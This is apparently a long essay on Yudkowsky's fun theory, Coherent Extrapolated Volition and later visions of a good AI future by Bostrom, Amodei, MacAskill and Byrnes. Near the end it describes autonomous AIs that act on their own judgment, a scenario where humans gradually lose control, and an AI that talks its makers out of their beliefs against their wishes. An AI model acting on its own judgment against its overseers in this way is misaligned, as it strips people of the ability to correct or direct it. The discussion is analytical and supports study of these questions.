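Perhaps Yudkowsky thought AI was inevitable. Vinge (1993), in *The Singularity*, asked whether progress towards superhuman intelligence could be avoided and, if not, whether people could guide events. Anyone who thinks it can't be avoided can only try to guide it, whether they hope for the result or fear it. Yudkowsky's posts fit this view fairly well. In 2008 he still doubted that a government could do anything sensible about Friendly AI. In an email of December 2002 that a commenter quoted back to him, he said he would like to see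 research on enhancing human intelligence, but that nobody was offering the hundred million dollars a year it needed, and that Moore's Law (the steady growth in computing power) was continuing in the meantime.

But he learned to distrust bans in the same place he learned to love technology. His own word for the arguments against relinquishment is "technophilic". They may be correct, but we can't treat his belief in inevitability as wholly separate from the identity it is supposed to compete with. Joy also thought these machines were coming, and he worked in the industry, but he did not share the transhumanists' hopes for them, and he asked for a halt. One man on each side proves very little, though the same comparison with a few hundred people would be informative.

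Fear of losing a race is a weaker explanation of how Yudkowsky started. He already wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible in 1996, and the race gave him another reason only when he noticed the danger from nanotechnology a year or two later. By 2008 he had also stopped accepting the race as a reason for haste. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told him in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that working out safety would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. Legg concluded that a group that insisted on safety first was unlikely to be first, and so its work was unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky replied that one has to ignore rivals and time pressure to see what the problem requires. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

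Neither reply quite deals with Legg's valid point that if the careful group finishes second, its care may make no difference, unless, as a later commenter suggested, the winner can use its results. Legg could have concluded that careful groups should try to slow everybody else down, but in that exchange he and the people who answered him were arguing about who would get there first and by what method.

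Yudkowsky himself gives the most weight to the pull of technical work. In 2008 he asked why he had not stopped sooner, and allowed that he might have flinched from slowing his progress towards the Singularity, "which was so right and so necessary". But mostly, he thought, he could not bear to give up saying that he was ready to start programming. Researchers gave credit to people with code, or at least a plan to write some, and very little to someone who said he was still trying to work out what the problem was. This could explain why someone with no transhumanist hopes would prefer building to banning, since people who enjoy mathematics may not want to campaign for a treaty.

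Money explains little in his case. He was urging people to hasten superintelligence nearly four years before he had an institute to fund, and the one time his funder, Atkins, appears in the story, thinking of him pushed Yudkowsky towards safety. Money could be a stronger motive for a researcher employed by a company that builds AI.

His accounts of technophilia's role are inconsistent. In one post he says it made him slow to see the danger, and in another he describes his break in 2002 as the moment when "my childhood technophilia finally broke". Yet in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he denies that any amount of technophilia was his ultimate flaw, and says it could not have led him astray if he had held his beliefs to a higher standard. These accounts can be reconciled if his love of technology set the direction and poor reasoning kept him going in it. The strongest evidence for some such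 influence is that he kept the same plan while his justifications for it changed. He argued first that superintelligence would be moral, then that it would arrive in time to prevent a worse disaster, then that it would have a fallback morality in case the first argument failed, and each time he concluded that he should go ahead at full speed.

To find out how far this holds for other people, one could ask AI safety researchers whether they would want a ban on superintelligence if they were certain that every country would obey it. Those who prefer building it safely only because they think bans fail, or because they fear a less careful rival, should say yes. Those whose hopes for the technology keep them from supporting a ban should say no, or ask when the ban would end. One could also ask about other bans. A researcher who says that no technology can be stopped, but is content with the treaty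 against biological weapons, is making an exception for AI and could be asked why.

The appeal of technical work and the effect of money need a different test, because people may not notice either influence on themselves. One could check whether researchers change their views on a halt after they leave a laboratory or lose a grant, while their estimate of the danger stays the same. Yudkowsky's institute has since come to favour stopping AI development. If its staff still want the long future that its founder wanted in 1996, that hope did not commit them to building AI, and something else changed their position, most likely their estimate of how long safety would take.

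## Fun theory: what a future worth living in would contain

In 1998 Yudkowsky told a correspondent that what mattered was that a superintelligence should exist, whether or not anyone lived to see what came next. A decade later, in blog posts from December 2008 and January 2009, he asked what people would do all day in a future that had gone well, and how they could keep enjoying it for thousands of years. He named the subject fun theory, and by "fun" he meant roughly whatever makes a life worth continuing, including difficult work and friendship as well as amusement. He called a future that is good to live in a eutopia, as opposed to a utopia that only sounds perfect.

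He wrote the posts partly because he thought hope for the future helped motivate people to work. *Fun Theory*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, quotes his introduction, where he warns that people may lose the will to work towards a good future if nobody can picture one worth having.

### The threat of boredom

George Orwell complained that Christian writers could not describe a heaven where an ordinary person would actively want to be. Yudkowsky thought writers of political utopias had failed in the same way, and that critics used this failure to argue against life extension. In their view, if nobody can think of anything worth doing for ten thousand years, a cure for ageing would only give people more time to be bored.

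The philosopher Bernard Williams made a well-known version of this argument. His example was a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has drunk an elixir of life and reached the age of 342. She has grown cold, and nothing gives her joy. Williams concluded that living for ever would necessarily be unappealing for creatures like us. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) reply that there are several kinds of immortality and several kinds of boredom, and that his conclusion fails for various combinations of them. Even if Williams is right about living for ever, that is no reason to refuse a few extra centuries, which are all that medicine for ageing could plausibly offer at first.

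Yudkowsky had tried to answer the charge of boredom once before, in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002). He looked for a single kind of fun that would never run out, since one would be enough to show that eternal life need not be boring. His candidate was solving new and complicated problems while caring about the result. He wrote this in January, some months before the change of mind he dates to the end of that year, and one of his caveats reflects his older views. If there was an objective morality, he said, fun might have nothing to do with it, and the paper would then be irrelevant. By December 2008 he had dropped this worry. According to LessWrong's summary of *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, one of the first posts in the series, no external authority tells us that humanity's future should not be fun.

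### What a good life would need

The series starts with novelty. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer exists as software and has programmed himself to take up a new vocation at random intervals and find it fascinating. He has written over three hundred comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. Now he carves table legs, has finished 162,329 of them, and is perfectly content. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this passage utterly horrifying. He could imagine carving one table leg if he learned something from it, but Peer learned nothing new from his last one.

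A Rubik's Cube shows what he means by learning something. Someone solving one for the first time has to discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place, and that no sequence can reach certain arrangements. A second scrambled cube may still be difficult, but the solver already knows this, and a larger cube adds little. Thinking Complete's *Implementations of immortality* (2018), an essay that builds on Yudkowsky's, makes a similar point about Go. Almost every game of Go is unique, yet a player would eventually tire of Go, then perhaps of chess, and at some point of board games altogether.

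Learning therefore uses up fun, and cleverer people use it up faster. Yudkowsky answers that they also gain access to more of it. A chimpanzee can't get bored with the ideas behind the Rubik's Cube because it can't understand them. For any mind, the enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and as a person learns, some problems become too easy while others come within reach. The number of problems a mind of size N can represent grows as 2 to the power N. Yudkowsky supposes, to be pessimistic, that the number of enjoyable ones grows only as N squared, in which case a mind ten times larger would still have a hundred times as many. He offers no measurement to support this, and says only that the argument gives people sufficient reason to hope.

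The argument that people could enjoy life indefinitely depends on their minds growing. Someone who stayed at the present human level would have a very large but finite number of lessons to learn, so people would eventually have to become posthuman. Yudkowsky accepted this, provided that they did not become smarter faster than they could make sense of what they already knew. A person who wants a cure for ageing and a few more centuries of life does not have to accept this argument.

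*31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) condenses the series into advice for anyone imagining a eutopia. After novelty, its main recommendation is the right kind of challenge. Making a video game easier does not always improve it, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of a life. He argues that machines should take over the drudgery so that people have time for harder and more interesting work. *Fun Theory in EverQuest*, a 2018 LessWrong post, applies this to online games and suggests that the makers of World of Warcraft accidentally lost something valuable when they took out all the work.

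People's actions also need lasting consequences. A person who played one excellent video game after another, with nothing carrying over, would not have a life story. A reader objected that the games need not be disconnected, since players remember and can discuss what they learned, and can compete or cooperate across many games. Yudkowsky had already found a harder problem in 2002. In a really safe world, nobody could ever save their partner's life, and perhaps nobody could do anything for a partner that the partner could not do alone. He considered simulated rescues in which the rescuer forgets the simulation, but he doubted whether a person in that state could still consent. He preferred the idea of helping a partner win something they badly wanted in a game against other real people. For the help to matter, though, the partner would have to be unhappy without it. So either a good future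 keeps a little unhappiness, or people alter their emotions until giving someone a great benefit feels as satisfying as averting a disaster. He did not settle which would be better.

The remaining demands concern the superintelligence. Yudkowsky wanted people to plan their own lives, and he thought a simple way to allow this was a world with stable rules that were the same for everyone. Whoever set it up would try to choose good rules at the start and then leave individuals alone. He also wanted much stronger minds to keep out of human affairs, because most people dislike being overshadowed. Help can do harm even when people are free to refuse it. An easy way round a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, and someone who could enter a perfect virtual world at any moment would have to keep resisting it without a single lapse of willpower.

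Yudkowsky suggests that people might barely notice a superintelligence in daily life if it had gone well, which may surprise anyone who expects transhumanists to want a machine that does everything for them.

### A guide to the rest of your life

An exchange in the comments on *Eutopia is Scary* (Yudkowsky, 2009) applies these rules to a particular case. Yudkowsky had suggested that a better world might hide its science textbooks so that people could make the discoveries themselves. A reader called Doug proposed keeping the textbooks but treating them like video-game walkthroughs, which tell players what to do next when they are stuck. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if someone handed Doug a walkthrough of the rest of his life and told him not to look at it unless he was stuck.

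Doug replied that he was already stuck with his job and his finances, so he would sort those out first. Then he would read any vague, general advice, lock the guide in a safe deposit box, and try to open it again only in an emergency. He would not look up winning lottery numbers, because that would be cheating. But he might search it for a cure for cancer, since he thought some things were worth a little cheating.

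By Yudkowsky's rules, the guide's main flaw is that a person who follows it no longer has to plan. Locking it away helps less than one might expect, because whenever Doug ran into trouble he would know that the answer was in the bank and that he was struggling only by choice. If he looked up a scientific discovery, he would lose the pleasure of making it. Looking up the cure for cancer is different, because Yudkowsky wanted to get rid of pointless and overwhelming suffering, and few people would call dying of cancer a challenge that life should contain.

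Another reader said that a guide that only warned of permanent mistakes would do no harm. A superintelligence could similarly cure diseases and prevent irreversible disasters but otherwise withhold its answers. The rules don't determine whether Doug's money troubles are drudgery that a good world would abolish or a difficulty he would later be glad to have overcome by himself.

### Why a better world would be frightening

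Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine Benjamin Franklin arriving in the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but parts of it would also amaze, disgust and frighten him. We would react the same way to a future better than our own, even if it had no hidden flaw. Yudkowsky thinks utopian writers miss this because they are trying to make readers comfortable.

He tested the idea by inventing a world that would shock him, adding any change he thought of that offended him but was arguably good. One was a taboo on discussing science in public, for the same reason people don't give away the ending of a film. He had expected to feel out of place there, but found the world so attractive that he began to wonder whether the textbooks should go after all. He suspected that he had designed his earlier, more sensible proposals to reassure people who live in constant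 danger of dying.

He knew this argument was easy to abuse. Most changes that would shock us would also make things worse, and he called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all bad inferences. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* argued that Franklin might be horrified because some things today are horrifying, and that it's hard for us to tell whether our morals have improved or merely changed. Another reader replied that we can tell these cases apart, since nuclear weapons would horrify Franklin because they are bad, while gay marriage would horrify him because of a taboo that people have since dropped. A third pointed out that the people who held such taboos probably thought of them as basic values.

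If Yudkowsky is right, nobody alive can reliably judge from a description whether a future would be good, which is a problem for anyone who has to tell a superintelligence what to aim for.

### Why nearly right might not be enough

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) connects fun theory to alignment. Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as human qualities so important that without any one of them, the future would lose most of the value we could expect from it. Boredom is the least obvious of the three, so he spends the post defending it.

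People don't get bored with breathing or with learning from evidence, and it would be a disaster if we did. We do get bored with repetition somewhere in between, such as playing the same level of a game forever, even if the colours change slightly on each attempt. An AI need not be like this. If its only goal were to make paperclips, it would look for better methods only until further searching would reduce the number it could make, and then use the best method it knew forever. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent would explore only while exploring served its goal, whereas people want new experiences for their own sake. He is replying to people who expect any intelligent agent to get bored because every agent needs to explore.

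Now suppose the AI has the much kinder goal of giving people the most enjoyable experiences possible, and its makers got everything right except boredom. It might find the single most enjoyable experience and repeat it for everyone, for ever. Yudkowsky imagines an alien civilisation that ended up this way, endlessly replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting game it had discovered. He used boredom as an example again in *Value is Fragile*, posted eleven days later. The claim that people care about many things, which no simple formula captures, is usually called the complexity of value. The fragility of value is the further claim that leaving out one of those things can ruin the result.

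The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose five things matter, and a future scores 10 out of 10 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. If its total value is the sum of the scores, it gets 40 out of 50, which is rather good. If its total value is the product, it gets 0. Yudkowsky's claim requires at least some parts of value to behave more like the product. This is very plausible for consciousness, since a world of cheerful behaviour that nobody experiences seems worthless. It is much less plausible for music, because a future without it would be poorer but could still be good.

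An omission from an AI's goal might also be worse than it first looks. An AI whose goal leaves out privacy, for instance, has no reason to preserve any of it, and would give up the last of it for a tiny gain in something its goal includes. So even if value is a sum, people should not expect the missing part to survive by luck.

Some people reject the example of boredom. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to "collapse … into orgasmium", meaning matter arranged to feel pure pleasure, once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Someone who values only pleasure would see no loss if an AI left out boredom.

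People's hopes for the future also affect how bad a nearly right AI seems to them. Suppose it kept everyone alive, healthy and comfortable in a world with nothing left to discover. Someone who only wanted humanity to survive would consider that a success, while Yudkowsky would think that most of the future's value had been lost. People with high hopes can therefore have more reason to worry about alignment than people with modest ones, even if both groups agree about the chance of extinction.

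### Letting the AI work out the list

If leaving something out is so dangerous, nobody should give an AI a list of 31 laws to enforce. In 2004, four years before he began the series, Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be.

Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what a person wants in a deeper sense than what they ask for. In his example, you want a diamond and ask for box A because you think it is there, but it is in box B. Your volition is to have box B, and an AI that understood this would not hand you the empty box. Extrapolating means predicting what you would want after learning a great deal and thinking it over. Coherence means that the AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they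 conflicted.

Franklin's case shows why Yudkowsky thought extrapolation was necessary. If someone had asked Franklin on his first day in our century which changes to reverse, he might have named some he would approve of after a few years here. CEV would go by the later judgement. Yudkowsky also had political reasons for proposing CEV. He did not want a few programmers to impose their tastes on everyone forever, and he hoped people would have less reason to fight over who wrote the AI's goals if those goals did not favour whoever wrote them.

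Nobody knows how to predict what billions of people would want under conditions that will never occur, as CEV requires. The prediction might also depend on details such as the order in which the imagined people learn things or who they talk to, and their wishes might not agree on much. Yudkowsky himself later said that CEV was too complicated to be the goal of the first advanced AI. For now, CEV is better read as an account of what it would mean for an AI to serve humanity than as a design.

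### Whose idea of fun?

Robin Hanson replied to *In Praise of Boredom* by asking whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He said many people are happy to win in the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car, they want it for the status, not to learn something from it. Another reader thought such lives probably changed more than they seemed to, and that most people would find a truly static world unbearable. The reader also suggested that people may value novelty more in the abstract than in their daily choices.

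Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, went through the laws one by one. Yudkowsky wanted people to live by their own strength, with tools they understood how to make. Alicorn wanted to play the flute now, even if she didn't take up whittling until some later century. She pointed out that our ancestors also ate food and listened to music that other people provided. She did not see why a life that was already wonderful had to keep getting better. She also hated the rule that improvements should come as surprises, since she might prefer a future she could predict.

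Alicorn's strongest complaint is that if a superintelligence could give people something but withholds it for the sake of their character, they will know that somebody decided to refuse them. She could accept a frightening eutopia more easily than a disappointing one.

In the comments, Vladimir Nesov replied that Yudkowsky had never meant the laws as rules for an AI to enforce, but as training for readers in noticing what is wrong with proposed utopias. He argued that because such rules are hard to get right, one should not write them by hand but program a way of finding out what they should be, which is essentially the idea behind CEV. Another commenter, Will Sawin, added that the world's rules could suit different individuals even if they did not choose the rules themselves.

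Nesov's reply deals with the charge that Yudkowsky was planning to impose his hobbies on everyone, but the disagreement about what people enjoy still matters to the hope. Someone who writes about AI and enjoys hard puzzles may find it natural that eternity should consist of harder puzzles. *In Defence of Inactivity*, a paper on the Christian heaven, argues that an unchanging and restful heaven avoids boredom better than one of endless progress. A commenter called taw noted that people in literary utopias never watch videos of kittens, although real people given a free choice of entertainment spend a great deal of time doing so. If tastes still differ this much after extrapolation, CEV would give little guidance on how people should spend their days, and an AI following it might only keep them safe and let them choose.

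### If people change what they enjoy

A more basic objection is that people with enough technology could change what they enjoy, so they wouldn't need an endless supply of novelty. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, does this and isn't bored. David Pearce, co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, expects future people to alter their brains so that boredom becomes impossible.

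Yudkowsky answers that once you let yourself be fascinated by table legs, you might as well take endless pleasure in noughts and crosses. Yet he allowed some changes of this kind. In 2002 he thought that a mind able to watch its own workings should stop finding the repetitive ones boring, and in 2009 he still thought this reasonable. He argued that routine mental operations, like breathing, support other activities that are interesting, while Peer's table legs support nothing. *31 Laws of Fun* accordingly advises changing the environment before changing minds, and preferring small changes to large ones.

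None of this would persuade someone like Peer, who has already made the change. *Fun Theory* offers the general defence that we can judge the future only by the values we have now. We can use some of these values to criticise others, and might decide that we would be better off without a taste for bloodshed, but we can't set them all aside. Williams had set a similar condition on immortality in his essay on the bored woman, that the life ahead should connect with the aims a person has now. On that view, Peer's future happiness gives his earlier self little reason to look forward to becoming him.

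One reader of the series worried that human preferences contain too little information to settle every detail of a future that lasts a billion years, and that people who keep changing themselves will increasingly follow chance influences. Another reader replied that a short formula for pi fixes its ten-thousandth digit, even if nobody has calculated that digit, and that present values might settle distant questions in the same way. The analogy holds only if human values resemble a formula with one correct answer, and CEV relies on much the same assumption. Yudkowsky had admitted in 2002 that his argument was "rather shaky" because it presumed that people would keep part of the human mind's design indefinitely.

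### Planning too early

A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Better and Better* dismissed planning for an ideal future as "premature optimization, we won't reach heaven". Such planning can also seem arrogant. Cold Takes' *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports that people in one set of discussions often used "utopian" to mean naive enough to think one knows how the world should be set up, and that one person associated the idea with totalitarianism. The essay also asks why there is a thriving academic literature on auctions but hardly any serious debate about what sort of world to aim for.

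Yudkowsky agreed that detailed planning has dangers. He warned that imagining a much better world too concretely can drain a person emotionally, and he thought it healthier to compare one's life with the past. He defended the series mainly as a way to motivate people. He said some people decline cryonics because they feel that life isn't very nice, and they might think again if someone showed them that it could be. One reader doubted this, because a picture of a better world might only make such people more unhappy with their own. Another reader reported an effect like the one Yudkowsky wanted, saying the series had made them much happier because they had previously assumed that everyone would die in some catastrophe.

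Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) returns to the question of what people would do in a solved world. Most of that question can wait if people survive and remain free to change their arrangements, because they can decide later, with more experience than anyone has now. They could not do this under a superintelligence that had fixed on one idea of a good life and would not let them revise it. Before switching on a superintelligence, its builders would have to settle at least whether people could still make such changes.

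## Later descriptions of the good outcome

Yudkowsky's rules of fun were a guide to judging other people's utopias, and he never described one of his own in full. Others interested in AI have tried to, some at about the same time and some much later. Their accounts differ over what people would do all day, how much people would change, and who would decide. These differences affect AI safety because people who hope for different futures want researchers to build different machines.

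### What people would do all day

Bostrom (2008) writes *Letter from Utopia* as one of the reader's possible future selves, who needs the reader's help to exist. The narrator has read every library in the blink of an eye and has experienced human life in slums, palaces and factories, but says almost nothing about how he spends an ordinary day. Instead, he asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, and says that moment is no closer to his own life than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. Miah (2007) replied to an early version with his own letter, *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, which told "Posthumanity" that it sounded like a lovely place, but that he feared his comments might make it less likely to come into being.

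Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* discusses how people would spend their days, which the letter leaves out. If machines did everything better than people, people would lose their jobs, and many of the things they do outside work would lose their purpose. Someone who runs to get fit would have no need to if a pill had the same effect, and a parent might learn that a machine would bring up the child better. Bostrom thinks that pleasure and rich experience would survive this, and that people could still set themselves artificial goals, as they do when they play games.

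Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a meaningful life in much more everyday terms in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He already spends plenty of time on video games, swimming and talking to friends, and when he tries to get faster at cycling up a mountain, it doesn't bother him that somebody else is much better at it. Most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He thinks meaning comes mostly from other people, and that anyone who wants a sense of accomplishment could still spend years on a difficult project, much as people now take up research or found companies.

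This works well for cycling, which is fun even for someone already fit, but less well for research. Much of the satisfaction of a discovery comes from learning something nobody knew, and a person who spends five years on a problem an AI could solve in a minute is in the same position as Yudkowsky's reader with the guide to his life in a safe deposit box. Perhaps people would come to treat science as they treat crosswords, but scientists might consider that a loss.

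Amodei finds the economic question harder than the question of meaning. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he expects the remaining 10% to grow until it keeps nearly everyone employed. Eventually, he thinks, AI will become so capable and cheap that this stops working, and the present economic system will no longer make sense. He mentions a universal basic income, which he suspects would be only a small part of the solution, and an economy of AIs that gives people resources according to what the AIs judge worth rewarding.

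### How far people would change

The future self in Bostrom's letter asks for three transformations. The first is to secure life, above all by defeating ageing, with preservation in liquid nitrogen as a backup and a later move of the mind to something more durable than a body. The second is to expand the mind, because there may be things as valuable as music that no human can notice. The third is to raise well-being by altering the brain, but cautiously, because every emotion has a function and removing one carelessly could do damage. Anyone who went through all three would be posthuman, although the future self says the change could be as gradual as growing up. He adds that guilt in Utopia is knowing that people could have created it sooner, a worry Bostrom returned to in a 2026 paper on timing.

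Amodei thinks powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after it arrives. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can run as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed.

He starts from the claim that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology, and that most of them are new tools such as CRISPR gene editing. He argues that these discoveries depend on talent more than on money or slow experiments, because the same few people make them repeatedly and because many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He concludes that millions of brilliant researchers could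 make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that they could go a hundred times as fast, since cells grow at their own speed and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about talent, and the evidence for that claim is thin. One would expect a few people to make repeated discoveries if skill mattered most, but also if an early success brought a scientist a better laboratory and more money.

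His forecasts include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He thought all this could happen within seven to twelve years of his essay, between 2031 and 2036, if powerful AI came early. He allowed that powerful AI could take much longer to arrive, which would push these dates back.

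Of Amodei's forecasts, a doubled lifespan is the closest to the old transhumanist hope. He supports it partly with the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, since another doubling would reach 150. But the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, so it is weak evidence that medicine can slow ageing. Amodei acknowledges this but still relies on the trend. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and some turtles live for 200 years. He notes that researchers might achieve the doubling within the period without being able to confirm it, since a ten-year study is too short to show that people will live to 150. He thinks that once people do live that long, medicine might keep improving fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want, though he says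 there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

He leaves out uploading, which he considers almost certainly possible in principle but expects to take longer than ten years even with powerful AI. He also thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the future sound like a fantasy for a narrow subculture. His own list still includes control over one's body, a better everyday state of mind and perhaps an unlimited lifespan, so he shares many of that subculture's hopes.

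Amodei says one of his main reasons for working on AI's risks is that they are the only thing standing between humanity and this future. This is unusually direct evidence of hope as a motive, but his company sells AI, and he acknowledges that companies can sound like propagandists when they praise the technology's benefits.

### Who would decide

Bostrom's future self offers no political advice, blueprint or timetable, and says that Utopia is neither a place nor a form of social organisation. Amodei, by contrast, wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and keeping chips from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until its opponents were better off accepting the same bargain. He expects AI to improve health almost by its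 nature, but sees no reason to expect it to favour democracy unless people make it do so.

His plan largely lets the leading governments decide what the future looks like, but he also seems to think they have little left to choose. Near the end of the essay he says that many different attempts to imagine a good world appear to arrive at roughly the same one, with fairness, cooperation and personal freedom.

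In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that each generation has included people who were confident they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to people who know more.

He therefore recommends aiming for a waystation he calls viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society can prepare for such a future before knowing what it is, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still get a good education. Viatopia might include material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed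 one version, the "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people work out what a flourishing society would be.

MacAskill thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time, the usual alternative to utopian planning, would not be enough, because it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first. Viatopia at least provides a test: whether a choice leaves society better able to guide its own future. But the test isn't neutral, since someone who believes that wealth corrupts people, or that their religion has already settled what a good life is, may not want abundance and open-ended debate even as a waystation.

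MacAskill's view of who should hold power in the meantime is close to Amodei's. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence would be safer than any single actor doing so. He also repeated that nobody should try to lock in today's best guesses forever.

### How narrow the target might be

MacAskill's caution rests partly on an argument he made with his colleague Fin Moorhouse in *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). They argue that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of what humanity could achieve. They borrow Yudkowsky's word "eutopia" but define it numerically, as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. A "mostly-great" future has at least 50%. The best feasible future is what would happen if things went better than in 9,999 out of 10,000 possible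 cases, and extinction has a value of zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages using gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with no war and with nature restored. Most people would surely choose this over the coin toss, which means they consider it "mostly great", or worth more than half as much as the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that this judgment is probably wrong.

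One reason is that such a world could contain an enormous mistake that nobody in it had noticed. If it had vast numbers of digital minds and their owners treated them as software, the minds might have far worse lives than they could have had. If the minds could vote, they might soon outnumber everyone else and run society, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. Filling the future with machines that felt nothing but bliss might be ideal if only pleasure matters and an almost total loss if friendship and achievement matter too, so none of these choices is safe on every reasonable view.

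They then model Yudkowsky's claim about the fragility of value mathematically. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each with a random score between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. The future at the 99.9th percentile, which represents the best feasible one in this model, scores about 0.48, so three-quarters of futures achieve less than about 7% of what is feasible.

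Good futures are rare in the model partly because the scores are assumed to be independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population, suffering and the use of space. High scores would then tend to occur together, and very good futures would be more common. The result also depends on multiplying the scores rather than adding them, so it is open to the same objection as Yudkowsky's claim.

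Scale is a further reason. If twice the resources can always produce twice the value, then a civilisation that could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies but filled only our own would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. A common-sense utopia near one star would achieve far less. A ceiling on how good a future can be might avoid this problem, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with a ceiling are also hard to satisfy. For instance, if good and bad things have separate ceilings, even a tiny proportion of suffering in a civilisation spread across the stars could add up to enough to cancel most of the good. One kind of view, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, is easy to satisfy, but they think it has other implausible consequences.

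Whether ordinary human lives count as success depends on these arguments. Someone who hoped that everyone now alive would be healthy and free would regard the common-sense utopia as an almost complete success. If value grows in proportion to resources, a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than the certainty of the common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical. Their own conclusion is less extreme, but they accept that it implies a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

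They use the argument to recommend working on how good the future will be if humanity survives, and they don't propose that anyone take such a gamble. They also don't claim that humanity will probably miss a narrow target, because people might recognise it and steer towards it. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reader's notes on the series of essays, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that it is much less clear how anyone can improve those futures. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor to the series worried that the percentages set the wrong mood, because a future with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one sounds barren, but our own world with all its pain removed might be worth no more.

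### Four endings for AI research

Researchers who agree that advanced AI is dangerous can still have very different ideas of what success would look like. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sorted people into four types by the future they seemed to be working towards. He described the types as caricatures.

| Vision | What happens | Who works on it or argues for it, according to Byrnes |
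|---|---|---|
| Helper AIs | AIs do what particular humans want | OpenAI, Anthropic and probably most safety researchers who work with machine learning |
| Autonomous AIs | AIs do what they think best, and humans soon lose control of the future | Byrnes himself, researchers on whole brain emulation, and people such as Rich Sutton who are content for AI to succeed humanity |
| Supercharged human brains | People enhance their brains or join them to AI | Ray Kurzweil, and companies that make brain implants |
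| Don't build it | Nobody builds such AI, either for now or ever | Campaign groups such as Pause AI |

Helper AIs are usually meant as a temporary stage in which people use them to solve the remaining technical problems, improve their institutions and then decide what to do next. This resembles viatopia, and it lets a company work on safety without saying what the long-term future should contain. Byrnes worries that the arrangement would be unstable, because anyone who let their AIs act faster and with less supervision would have an advantage over people who didn't. Human control could then gradually disappear without anybody having chosen that.

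The word "aligned" means different things in different visions. A helper is aligned if it does what its supervisor has in mind, which it can usually find out by asking. An autonomous AI would face decisions that no human understood, sometimes with nobody to ask, so its makers would first have to work out what it should be trying to do. In the comments, Byrnes gives two examples. An AI that rents a laboratory, orders parts and invents a better solar cell on its own is still close to a helper, because its makers wanted a better solar cell. An AI built by religious fundamentalists that only talks to them, but notices errors in their beliefs and persuades them to give up their faith, is much closer to an autonomous one, although it has done far less in the world. Its makers would say it had failed, while someone who wants AI to follow the values people would hold after reflection might call it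 a success.

In his own research, Byrnes wants to work out which inborn human drives produce friendship, compassion and boredom, and to give an AI something like the nobler ones. He could not predict what such an AI would do, but he would be inclined to trust it as he trusts the next generation of humans. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks that without such drives there would be little reason to be glad the AI existed.

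He dislikes the idea of creating a new intelligent species when most people presumably don't want one, and he calls its values a single point of failure. He prepares for this future because he thinks it will probably happen whether or not it is a good idea. A researcher's choice of project is therefore poor evidence of what they hope for, since it can just as easily reflect what they expect.

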